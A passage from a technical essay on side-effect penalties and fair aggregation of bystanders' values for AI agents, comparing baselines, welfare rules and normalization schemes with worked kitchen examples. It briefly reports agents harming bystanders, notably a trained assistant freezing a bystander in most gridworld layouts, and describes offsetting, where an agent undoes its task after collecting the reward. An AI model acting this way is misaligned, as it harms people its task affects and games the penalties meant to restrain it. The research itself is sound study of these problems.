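Truncation also removes the reward for helping, so the agent in the *Cookies* scenario would have no reason to preheat the oven. It can also make an agent too cautious when 𝒱 represents uncertainty about one person's goal. Suppose an action would raise a student's value by 10 under a goal with a probability of 0.9 and lower it by 1 under the only other possible goal. The expected gain is 8.9, but counting gains as zero before averaging gives an expected loss of 0.1. A designer can avoid this by averaging over the student's possible goals before truncating.

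### Six agents and a doll

Alamdari and colleagues compared their three versions of F in a gridworld with six agents and one doll. Each agent wants to play with the doll and then leave by the door it entered by, and gets a reward of −1 for each step. Agent 1 goes first and can leave the doll somewhere for the next agent. The set 𝒱 contained the agents' optimal value functions, all equally likely. The caring coefficients were α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, so, ignoring discounting, agent 1 would take up to ten extra steps to save the agents in 𝒱 one step on average.

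| What agent 1's reward includes | Where the doll ends up |
|---|---|
| Average of the values | As close as possible to the majority |
| Lowest value | Where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest |
| Average of the truncated values | Where it already was |
| Future tasks, valued as agent 1's own | At agent 1's own door |
| Own task only | Agent 1 takes it away |

In the third case the doll stays put because moving it would make agent 6 worse off. The majority would benefit from a move, but truncation gives their gains no weight. Agent 6 thus keeps an advantage that comes from the doll's starting position. If the doll had started beside a different agent, the same reward would have protected that agent's advantage.

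The experiment shows that the three versions can lead to three different behaviors with the same task and the same bystanders. It can't show how often they would differ in environments that weren't designed to separate them. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate one layout, in which agent 1 knows the value functions exactly, and they report where the doll goes but not what each agent gains or loses. They also compare losses with levels only for averages, since the worst-case version used the lowest level and no run used the largest loss.

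### Which baseline to use

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) split a side-effect penalty into a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. They found that each part can create its own bad incentives.

The initial state is the simplest baseline and requires no computation. But as *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out, it attributes every change to the agent, including those that would have happened anyway. Suppose B takes the last of the shared milk while the robot is cooking. B's value rises from 20 to 22 and A's falls from 20 to 18. With truncation at the initial state, A's loss of 2 counts against the robot if it lets this happen, and no loss counts if it stops B. *Low impact agency* (2023) calls this the interference problem and rejects the initial state as a baseline because of it. The problem can't occur in the setting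 of Alamdari and colleagues, because bystanders wait until the agent has finished.

The choice of initial state also matters when an agent works repeatedly. If the robot follows Plan 4 every evening, the losses last, and the baseline is reset each evening, then D loses 1 per evening and has nothing left after eight, but each penalty reflects only that evening's loss. A baseline fixed on the day of deployment would reveal the accumulated loss, and so would any rule that depends on D's level.

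The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. In the milk example, it gives A 18 and B 22, so leaving B alone counts as no loss and stopping B counts as a loss of 2. To compute this baseline, the designer must simulate what people would have done without the agent. The baseline can also lead to *offsetting*, which *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes as undoing the result of a task after collecting the reward. For example, a robot that has reserved the kitchen table for its user might cancel the booking to restore the other students' access. Some offsetting is desirable, such as closing a fridge door after opening it.

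The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it for an agent penalized only for negative changes, because it avoids penalizing the same effect again and gives inaction no penalty. But once the robot has opened the fridge, leaving it open also incurs no penalty, and a penalty on losses offers no reward for closing it. This baseline also changes with the agent's earlier actions instead of staying constant, so even a plain sum of changes can rank plans differently from a sum of levels.

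Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. A robot that stops moving while holding a pan of hot oil may hurt someone. Krakovna and colleagues accept this in their work on future tasks, where the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be a good course of action. A bad default outcome isn't a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that this literature uses baselines to measure impact, not to set a standard of performance.

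A medical example shows a problem with measuring harm against inaction. A disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. By their measure, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, those it kills who would otherwise have recovered. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody by this measure. They compare each treatment with all the alternatives and take being cured as the default. On this basis, Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% are patients who die under Treatment 1 and would have survived under Treatment 2.

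Their default can be a norm instead of a prediction. Leaving aside their conditions on causation, the harm to a person is the lower of the default and the best available alternative, minus what the person actually gets. If a waiter can expect a $20 tip but the customer has only $5, a $1 tip harms the waiter but a $5 tip doesn't. Suppose the default is 12 for each of the four bystanders. Plan 1 then harms C by 6, Plan 2 harms D by 4, and Plan 4 harms D by 1. Plan 3 harms nobody, since D gets 8 and no plan gives D more. Plan 3 had the largest total loss of the four when the baseline was the initial state.

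### Measuring a bystander's loss against a reference policy

A designer can also compare the agent with another agent in the same place. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) does this for an assistant that serves one user while a bystander is present. It measures the bystander's *empowerment*, the mutual information between the bystander's next few actions and the state that follows. This is how many bits someone could learn about the outcome from knowing the actions. A bystander whose four equally likely moves lead to four different squares has 2 bits of empowerment, and one whose moves all lead to the same square has none.

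Let J(π) be the bystander's expected empowerment, added up over time with discounting, when the assistant follows policy π. Bystander disempowerment is then:

D = J(reference policy) − J(trained policy)

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. Yang and colleagues tested this on random 5×5 grids with walls and boxes, where the user and the bystander each headed for goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. They trained the assistant with a reward either for increasing the user's empowerment or for helping the user reach an inferred goal, and neither reward included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, out of 100 for each level of ability.

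| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the gap in the last row comes from what the assistant learned. When it pursued the user's inferred goal, it froze the bystander for three time steps whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise.

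The range of 27% to 96% depends on the reference policy, which chose its actions at random. A random assistant still moves boxes, although Yang and colleagues describe this policy as no assistance. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner. The trained assistant left the box there because moving it would never have helped the user, while a random assistant would sometimes have moved it. The trained assistant therefore counts as disempowering the bystander by omission. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, it would show no loss, because the bystander would have stayed in the corner anyway.

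Comparing the trained assistant with a random policy can also miss losses. If freezing is one of the random policy's actions, it will sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the standard for the trained assistant. The percentages also count every layout with a positive D, however small. They are a poor guide to how common the problem is in real shared spaces, because the layouts come from a program that places boxes around the user.

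As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This objective uses levels and requires no reference policy. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

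### The largest complaint

Minimax loss resembles a view in moral philosophy that a choice must be justifiable to each person separately. Nagel, in *The Justification of Equality*, proposes looking for the outcome that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". But an outcome can be unacceptable to someone for reasons other than a loss. Nagel imagines a parent with a healthy child and a child with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would thrive. The healthy child has more to gain, but Nagel finds it more urgent to help the disabled child, who is worse off. On this view, D could have a stronger complaint about falling from 8 to 4 than A has about falling from 20 to 14.

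T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, gives losses a clearer role. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Voorhoeve's *Should Losses Count?* examines an interpretation called the Complaint Model, in which a person's complaint is stronger the lower their level and the larger their loss. The loss is the gap between what they get and what they would have had under the option best for them, so the model uses no initial state.

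Voorhoeve illustrates the appeal of the Complaint Model with a council that can either improve a park for Bob or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view. If the council improves the park, Ann is at 49 and Bob at 52. If it removes the wall, Ann is at 79 and Bob at 48. Maximin chooses the park because the worse-off person is then at 49 rather than 48, so Ann forgoes 30 for Bob to gain 4. Under the Complaint Model, Ann can point to the size of her loss.

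To combine level and loss, Voorhoeve converts each level into a moral value that rises more slowly at higher levels, such as its square root, and measures a person's complaint as their loss of moral value. For the four bystanders, this method favors Plan 4 in a pairwise comparison with each of the other plans. For example, D gets 4 under Plan 2 instead of 7 under Plan 4, so D's complaint against Plan 2 is √7 − √4, or about 0.65. A and B have the largest complaints against Plan 4 in that comparison, at about 0.13 each.

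Voorhoeve nevertheless rejects the Complaint Model because of the following case. On an island, 900 patients have a disease that gets worse every day until they receive treatment. The first route reaches one patient a day from day 1 to day 900, with patient 900 last. The second reaches patient 900 on day 2 and everyone else two days later than the first route would. The Complaint Model selects the second route because patient 900 has 898 days at stake and the others have only two each. But the second route treats patients on days 2 to 901 instead of days 1 to 900, so every place in the queue is a day worse. A rule that satisfies both anonymity and the Pareto principle must therefore choose the first route.

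A penalty that used the patients' initial state as the baseline would avoid this mistake, because they all start in good health. The largest loss would be 900 days on the first route and 901 on the second. The problem returns when baselines are unequal. If A starts at 20 and D at 8, minimax loss ranks final levels of 8 for A and 6 for D above levels of 7 for A and 8 for D, because the largest loss, which is A's in both cases, is 12 instead of 13. Yet the second outcome has a higher lowest level (7 instead of 6) and the same highest level (8).

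Adding up complaints would give the right answer in the island case, but Voorhoeve shows that measuring losses would then make no difference to the choice. The value of each person's best option is a constant, so it cancels out as a fixed baseline does, leaving only a sum of moral values. Parfit (2017) objects that Scanlon's theory does not take into account how many people bear a burden. Giving one person twenty more years of life could then take precedence over giving a thousand people five more years each. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) writes that developing a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability to others may have been a mistake.

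### Priority to people at a low level

The sum of moral values that remains is a form of what Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Only the person's absolute level counts. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which is hard no matter how many people live lower down. The view therefore differs from egalitarianism, which holds that leveling down the better-off is in one way an improvement. It also differs from complaints about inequality itself. Voorhoeve associates these with Larry Temkin, who holds that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.

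The Priority View is less extreme than maximin, because large enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh a small benefit to the worst-off. Parfit gives no formula for how large those benefits must be. If we add up the square roots of people's levels, the totals for Plans 1 to 4 are about 14.22, 14.00, 14.05 and 14.39, so Plan 4 comes first. These totals don't depend on D's baseline of 8, so D's claim would be just as strong if D had started at 20.

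### Holdings that a baseline protects

Beckers and colleagues discuss a case that supports keeping a baseline. Five patients will die without organ transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. Killing him gives the higher sum of levels. If the baseline is everyone's current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody. A rule based only on final levels cannot directly account for the fact that Billy already had his organs.

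The same feature protects holdings that people should not have. Suppose part of A's 20 comes from a shelf A took from D, and returning it would put A at 17 and D at 11. The truncated sum falls from 68 to 65 because it counts A's loss but not D's gain. Maximin on levels rises from 8 to 11.

Parfit's discussion of windfalls strengthens this objection. If the wind blows manna into some people's laps, he argues, the fact that it fell on them doesn't make it theirs. The doll near agent 6 was a windfall of this kind. Robert Nozick, whom Parfit is answering, believes that people can be entitled to what they hold, but that only history can show whether they are. The initial state contains no history, so a penalty for losses measured from it protects a stolen shelf and a purchased one equally, which neither philosopher would accept.

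One reply is that a side-effect penalty is meant to limit the harm an agent does, not to redistribute what people have. The robot's job is to cook. D would have started at a low level even without the robot, so by the reasoning of Krakovna and colleagues that low level isn't a side effect. A robot that moved people's belongings to improve the distribution would also rely on its own estimates of how well off everyone is.

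This is a good reason not to reward the robot for taking the shelf from A. It doesn't justify minimax loss, because all four plans impose losses and the designer still has to decide who should bear them. Choosing Plan 3 or Plan 4 over Plan 2 doesn't give D anything D didn't already have.

A designer can therefore use the baseline to decide what counts as harm, and levels to decide whose harm matters more. This means truncating each level at its baseline and then applying a rule for levels:

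F = W(min(v₁, b₁), …, min(vₙ, bₙ))

With maximin as W, the robot still chooses Plan 3 and gains nothing by moving the shelf, since D counts as 8 either way. But if the user asks the robot to return the shelf, a rule such as leximin or the sum will count A's loss of 3 against the task. The designer could correct this by setting the baselines to what A and D are entitled to, 17 and 11. That would make leaving the shelf where it is count as a loss of 3 to D, which gives the robot a reason to return it without being asked.

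## Putting bystanders' values on a common scale

The calculations so far treat one point of A's value as worth the same as one point of C's, but learned value functions may not be on the same scale. Alamdari and colleagues list this among the limitations of their considerate reward, noting that "different agents may gain rewards at very different scales." They suggest correcting for it with the caring coefficients, but add that the right ones may be hard to find.

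### Why the numbers differ

Two people can care equally about the kitchen and still have very different value functions, for several reasons:

- *Reward units.* One student's value function counts −1 per action and another's counts −10. If each needs one extra action, the first appears to lose 1 and the second 10.
- *Discount factor.* A reward of 1 a day, continuing forever, has a value of 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.
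- *Horizon.* Without discounting, a loss of 1 a day adds up to 7 if the model looks a week ahead and 30 if it looks a month ahead. The difference is real if one student is moving out next week. It is arbitrary if the designer cut one calculation off earlier.
- *Added constants.* Suppose a student will finish cooking whatever happens. Giving them an extra 100 points for the finished meal raises their value by 100 in every state, but changes nothing about what they want.

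Observing people's behavior doesn't put their values on a common scale. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what someone does, but Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling a reward function leaves the person's best policy unchanged. The same behavior therefore fits both the original function and the doubled one.

Setting C's caring coefficient to 0.1 would cancel a tenfold inflation of C's values. But the coefficient would then both convert C's units and set how much C matters, and a reviewer who saw 0.1 could not tell which was meant. The coefficient also wouldn't remove a constant added to C's values, and such a constant matters for rules that compare levels.

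### What each rule tolerates

For each rule, the table lists the changes of scale that leave its ranking of plans unchanged, assuming that baselines and disagreement points change along with the values.

| Rule | Rescaling each person separately | Shifting each person separately | One common rescaling | What the designer must compare between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | Yes | Yes | Gains and losses |
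| Maximin, leximin | No | No | Yes | Levels |
| Minimax loss | No | Yes | Yes | Losses |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, once each person has a zero point |
| Generalized Gini | No | No | Yes | Levels, and gains and losses |

Rescaling everyone's values by the same factor can still change what the agent does, because it changes the size of F relative to the agent's own reward. Multiplying everyone's values by 10 multiplies their sum by 10, which has the same effect as raising α₂ tenfold. With four people, the same change multiplies the Nash product by 10,000.

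This way of classifying rules comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with numerical utilities in 1970 and found that the impossibility remains unless we can compare the numbers between people, as Roberts (2006) recounts in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. This is because one of Arrow's conditions is that the choice between two options may depend only on what people think of those two. If the unit and zero of each person's scale are arbitrary, we can tell from their numbers for the two options only which one they prefer.

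Different kinds of comparison lead to different rules. If we can compare gains and losses but not levels, the sum is the only rule that meets Arrow's conditions and treats everyone alike. If we can compare only levels, and we give the worse-off at least as much weight as the better-off, we get maximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) present similar results for two other rules in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, under some further technical conditions. The Nash product follows if each person has a fixed zero but an arbitrary unit. The generalized Gini rule follows from the Pigou–Dalton principle if everyone shares an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero.

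A designer who has no grounds for saying that D is worse off than A therefore has no grounds for using maximin, however morally attractive it seems. Adding up the square roots of levels, which gave priority to people at a low level, also requires a shared zero that isn't arbitrary. If we add 100 to every level in the four plans, that rule switches from Plan 4 to Plan 1.

### Multiplying one bystander's values by ten

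If the designer had learned C's value function in units that made all of C's values ten times as large, C's situation would be exactly the same.

| | A | B | C | D | Sum of levels | Lowest level | Product of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 8 | 108 | **8** | 192,000 |
| Plan 2 | 16 | 16 | 160 | 4 | 196 | 4 | 163,840 |
| Plan 3 | 14 | 14 | 140 | 8 | 176 | **8** | 219,520 |
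| Plan 4 | 15 | 15 | 160 | 7 | **197** | 7 | **252,000** |

The sum now chooses Plan 4 instead of Plan 1, because C's losses count ten times as much. Maximin previously chose Plan 3 alone but now ties it with Plan 1, because C no longer looks badly off there. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest levels, 20 and 14, and picks Plan 1. Inflating C's numbers therefore helps C under the sum but leaves C with the largest loss under leximin. Minimax loss now ties Plans 2 and 4, since C loses 40 under both. The Nash product still chooses Plan 4, because every plan's product has grown by the same factor.

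A scaling factor much smaller than ten can change which plan the sum rule selects. Compared with Plan 4, Plan 1 gives A and B 5 more points each and D 1 more, but gives C 10 fewer. If one of C's points is worth more than 1.1 of anyone else's, Plan 4 has the higher total.

### A range from zero to one

The oldest remedy gives each person's worst plan a score of 0 and their best plan a score of 1:

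kᵢ = (vᵢ − i's lowest value) ÷ (i's highest value − i's lowest value)

Adding up these scores is called *relative utilitarianism*. The subtractions remove any constant and the division removes any unit, so nobody gains influence merely from having large numbers. D'Aspremont and Gevers also describe work by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens that derives the rule from axioms, including anonymity and the Pareto principle.

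The weakness is that the scores depend on which plans the designer includes. Suppose the list also contains Plan 6, which everyone considers the worst. In it, the robot floods the kitchen, leaving A and B at 0, C at 5 and D at 3.

| | A | B | C | D | Total | Total if the list includes Plan 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **3.00** | 3.09 |
| Plan 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 2.80 |
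| Plan 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.80 | 3.22 |
| Plan 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.08 | **3.30** |

For A, Plans 1 and 4 differ by 5 points. Without Plan 6, A's range is 6, so this difference is most of the range. With Plan 6, A's range is 20, and the same 5 points are only a quarter of it. C's range hardly changes, so C gains influence relative to A and B. As a result, adding Plan 6 moves Plan 4 ahead of Plan 1, even though nobody would choose Plan 6.

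Arrow made this criticism of relative utilitarianism. D'Aspremont and Gevers think it is much weaker if the list always includes the worst imaginable outcome for each person. For the robot, this would mean measuring the range over everything it could possibly do, so the weights would depend on remote disasters. If the robot could ruin A's life but only annoy C, A's ordinary losses in the kitchen would be close to zero on A's scale.

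Scaling each person's values by their range also gives extra weight to people with little at stake. D's values for the original four plans span 4 points and C's span 10, so one of D's points counts two and a half times as much as one of C's. The effect is strongest when there are only two plans. Everyone who has a preference then gives one plan 1 and the other 0, and the rule becomes a majority vote, in which two people who would each lose 0.1 outvote one who would lose 14.

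### Equal variance

Philosophers have met the same problem in work on moral uncertainty. Someone who isn't sure which moral theory is correct may want to weigh what several theories imply, but each theory measures value in its own units. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats the two problems together and argues for giving every person or theory the same variance:

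zᵢ = (vᵢ − i's average value) ÷ (standard deviation of i's values)

The argument for dividing each person's values by their standard deviation is that this most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". A zero-to-one scale is set only by the two extremes, so someone who puts half of the plans at the top and half at the bottom moves the total more, on average, than someone who puts most plans in the middle. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this advantage.

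With equal variance, the result still depends on which plans are listed. Adding up these scores selects Plan 1 from the original four, but Plan 4 once the list includes the flood. Listing one plan several times in slightly different versions also changes the variance, but not the range. With only two plans, equal variance also turns the sum into a majority vote.

A further objection concerns repeated decisions. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalization, can recommend a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards. The same can happen to bystanders. Suppose that on each of three evenings the robot can do something that gives two bystanders 1 point each and takes 3 from a third, with a different person losing each time. If values are normalized separately each evening,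 the two small gains outweigh the larger loss, so the robot acts. After three evenings, each person has gained 2 and lost 3, so everyone is worse off than if the robot had never acted. Normalizing once over all possible three-evening plans avoids this result, because the three people's scales are then identical, but the robot would have to know in advance which decisions were coming.

### Share of the baseline

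A designer can also divide each bystander's value by its baseline, which doesn't require a list of plans. Everyone then starts at 1, and each loss is a percentage of the baseline.

| | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | D's loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Plan 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Plan 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Plan 4 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 12.5% | **25%** |

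Minimax loss now selects Plan 4 instead of Plan 2, because D's drop from 8 to 4 counts as a loss of half of what D had. Maximin also selects Plan 4, because the two rules agree when everyone has the same baseline. The sum still selects Plan 1, which has the smallest total percentage loss.

Measuring a loss as a percentage of the baseline value makes sense only if the value scale has a meaningful zero. When the robot left the salt on a high shelf, the student had to take one extra action, and the student's value fell from −5 to −6. Dividing the new value by the baseline gives 1.2, which looks like an improvement. If finishing the meal earns a reward of 10, the same extra action lowers the value from 5 to 4, a loss of 20%. If the reward is 100, the value falls from 95 to 94, a loss of about 1%.

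Small stakes can again look large. A visitor who will use the kitchen once might have a baseline of 1 and lose half of it. By this measure, that loss equals a resident's fall from 20 to 10.

### Probabilities of reaching goals and other shared units

It may be better to choose a meaningful unit from the start. If a person's value is the probability that they can achieve their goal, 0 and 1 mean the same thing for everyone. A value function equals this probability if the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.

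Alamdari et al. used a simple version in the mail-room experiment, where each colleague either could or could not reach the key. This lets them describe the caring coefficient α₂ as a "budget", the amount of reward the agent would give up to keep a task possible.

However, this measure counts all goals alike, so someone who can't bake cookies loses as much as someone who can't reach their insulin in the fridge. It also ignores inconvenience. In the *Salt* scenario, the next cook can still reach the top shelf with extra effort, so the probability of success stays at 1 and the loss is zero. Adding a discount factor makes delays count, but then a slow person has a lower value than a fast one even when both are certain to succeed. Alamdari and colleagues also give a formula that multiplies the 0 or 1 for each task by the value of the resulting state. This captures importance and delay but brings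 back the arbitrary units.

Money could also serve as the common scale. Roberts describes a *money-metric* utility, which is the income that would make a person as well off in some benchmark situation as they actually are. The designer could ask how much income A would have to lose in a tidy kitchen to be as badly off as in an untidy one. Everyone's loss would then be measured in dollars. But treating equal sums as equally important is a moral assumption, and a doubtful one when A is rich and D is poor.

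### Working with rough comparisons

Designers rarely know the exact conversion rates between people's values, but they usually know something about them. Roberts quotes Sen's example of Emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. Sen proposed setting limits on how far people's units could differ and ranking two options only when every conversion rate within those limits puts them in the same order.

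Suppose we are confident that no bystander's point is worth more than 1.4 times anyone else's. Under the sum rule, Plan 4 beats Plan 3 at every permitted rate, since D's gain of 1 point from switching to Plan 3 can't outweigh the 4 points the others lose. Plan 4 also beats Plan 2, because D's 3 extra points outweigh the 2 points A and B lose in total. Plans 1 and 4 remain unranked, since 1.4 is above the critical rate of 1.1.

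This is more informative than any single normalization. If the sum is the right rule, the designer can reject Plans 2 and 3, and the choice between Plans 1 and 4 depends on how C's points compare with the others'. That comparison is worth investigating, for example by asking C how much trouble each plan would cause. If no evidence settles it, the sum gives no firm reason to put the whole loss on C.

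### Ranking policies instead of comparing values

*Policy Aggregation* avoids comparisons of strength altogether. It uses only the order in which each person ranks the agent's possible policies. Applying an ordinary voting rule would require a list of every policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia replace counting with volumes:

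1. They describe each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state. Plotted as points, all the possible policies fill a many-sided solid called the *occupancy polytope*.
2. For each person, they find the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that the person likes no better than a given policy. This share is the policy's rank for that person. A rank of 0.8 means that the policy is at least as good, for that person, as 80% of policies drawn at random from the solid.
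3. They combine the ranks with a voting or fairness rule.

Rescaling or shifting someone's rewards leaves their ranks unchanged. A designer could apply the method to bystanders by treating each bystander's value of the final state as a reward that arrives when the agent finishes.

One of the rules, *max-quantile fairness*, is maximin applied to ranks instead of levels, so it makes the lowest rank as high as possible. However many people there are, some policy has a rank of at least 1/e (about 37%) for every one of them. The proof uses the solid's center of mass. Each person's rewards define a flat cut through that point, with the policies they like less on one side, and by a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, each side holds at least 1/e of the volume. No higher bound holds in general, because when there is one state and each action is a different person's favorite, the best achievable lowest rank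 approaches 1/e as the number of actions grows.

The center is a poor choice of policy because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The algorithm therefore searches for the highest rank that a policy can reach for everyone at once, using linear programming to test each candidate rank. The *Borda count* instead adds up the ranks. Approval voting counts the people for whom a policy ranks above some threshold. Finding the approval winner is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8, though practical solvers could handle the examples in the paper.

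In the experiments, an agent guarded five warehouses but could inspect only one at a time. Each person cared about certain warehouses, and Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia put each person's penalties for incidents on a randomly chosen scale. The table shows the results for five people who each cared about one warehouse, averaged over ten runs. Lower is better for the Gini index, which measures inequality, and higher is better for the geometric mean.

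| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of normalized returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Leximin | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The sum almost ignored one person. But the experiment tests sensitivity to scale more than it tests ordinal methods. The sum and leximin used the distorted rewards, while the scoring used returns normalized to between zero and one. The experiment did not include a sum of normalized returns, which would have been the closest competitor.

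Small problems take a moderate amount of computing. With 243 states, six actions and ten people, sampling 500,000 random policies took up to two hours, and every rule then ran in under ten minutes. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia say the method needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states or actions.

For side effects, the bigger problem is that ranks discard information about severity, so they don't distinguish an annoyance from an injury. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that the Borda count can go badly wrong when three selfish people share a cake. Every available division gives the first person less than a third and splits the rest equally between the other two. The Borda count then favors whichever division gives the first person least, because two of the three prefer it. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider the method decent for politics but unsuitable for judging outcomes.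 Max-quantile fairness would not push the first person to the bottom, since it protects the lowest rank.

Ranks also depend on which other options are being ranked. The Borda count selects Plan 1 when the list contains only the four plans, but it selects Plan 2 if the designer lists Plan 3 six times in trivially different versions. Using volumes removes the need for a list, but the volumes depend on how the designer has divided the world into states and actions. A guarantee relative to random policies may also be worth little. A robot that acts at random in a kitchen will usually make a mess, so a policy can beat most random ones for everybody and still do considerable harm.

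*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment* (Alamdari et al.) suggests a more limited use of voting, which is to produce one collective value function within each subgroup of bystanders. The designer would still have to compare the subgroups.

### Exaggerated stakes

If bystanders report their own values, the choice of scale affects what they can gain by lying. Under a plain sum, C only has to overstate every value by a little more than 10% to move the agent from Plan 1 to Plan 4, which raises C's true level from 6 to 16.

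Normalizing from zero to one makes this lie useless, because multiplying all of one's values by the same number then has no effect. People can still misstate how their values are spread between the extremes. When the list includes the flood, the agent chooses Plan 4 if everyone reports honestly. But if A claims that every plan except Plan 1 would be as bad as the flood, Plan 4's total falls from 3.30 to 2.55, while Plan 1's stays at 3.09. The agent then chooses Plan 1, and A gets 20 instead of 15.

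*Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalization that respects the Pareto principle either rewards some lies or lets one person dictate the result. Ordinal voting has the same weakness, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a false ranking. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia conjecture that a similar result holds for their method.

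They expect manipulation to be harder when the system learns rewards from behavior instead of asking people to report them. A would then have to act, day after day, as if every plan but one were a disaster, and predict how doing so would change the final policy. Learning from behavior therefore offers some protection against false reports, but it cannot reveal anyone's units, so the designer still has to choose a scale.

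## Summing the losses

Once bystanders' values are on a common scale, the simplest way to combine their losses is to add them. A point lost by one bystander then cancels a point saved for any other, however much either has already lost. C falling from 7 to 6 counts the same as A falling from 20 to 19.

### Why the harm ends up in one place

Suppose the robot can also choose something between Plan 4 and Plan 1, for example by moving part of its mess from the others' space into C's. If it goes a fraction t of the way from Plan 4 to Plan 1, the levels are:

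- A and B: 15 + 5t each
- C: 16 − 10t
- D: 7 + t
- total: 53 + t

Each point C loses spares the others 1.1 points between them. The sum gives C's tenth point the same weight as the first, so the total rises at a constant rate and the agent goes all the way to t = 1, where C bears the entire loss of 14. If the agent added up the square roots of the levels instead, it would stop about a third of the way along, with C at about 12.6.

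The same thing happens whenever an agent has a fixed amount of trouble to distribute and each unit causes bystander i a constant loss cᵢ. The total loss is smallest when the bystander with the lowest cᵢ gets all the trouble, even if the next-lowest cᵢ is only 1% higher. The sum rule spreads trouble only if spreading it lowers the total loss under the bystanders' value functions, for example because a second hour of noise bothers C more than the first.

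### More bystanders

What happens to C also depends on how many other people there are. The table gives the total loss under each plan for different numbers of people in the same position as A and B.

| People in A and B's position | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 12 | **10** |
| 2 | **14** | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| 10 | **14** | 48 | 66 | 55 |

If A is there without B, the agent chooses Plan 4 and C loses 4 points. If B is also there, the agent chooses Plan 1 and C loses 14. With m people in the group, Plan 1 beats Plan 4 if it saves each of them more than 9/m points, so the saving needed per person shrinks as the group grows. For a thousand people, the threshold is 0.009 points each.

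Dividing the total by the number of bystanders, as the first version of F does when everyone has the same weight, changes how much a loss counts against the agent's own reward but not how the plans rank against one another. With α₂ = 1, the agent loses 3.5 points for C's loss of 14 if there are four bystanders, but only 0.14 if there are a hundred, which is too little for it to take even one extra step to prevent C's loss.

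### One colleague in five

The key-storage experiment of Alamdari et al. shows this effect. The agent had to leave the mail-room key in one of three places. With five equally likely colleagues, and ignoring discounting, putting the key within reach of one more was worth α₂/5 of the agent's own steps.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | Steps the agent will take to serve one more colleague | Colleagues who can reach the key |
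|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 25 | 5 | 100% |

At 5, the agent made the detour to the second place because serving two more colleagues was worth up to two steps. Going on to the third place would have served only one more, and one step's worth of reward was too little to justify the walk. At 25, the reward for serving that one colleague was large enough.

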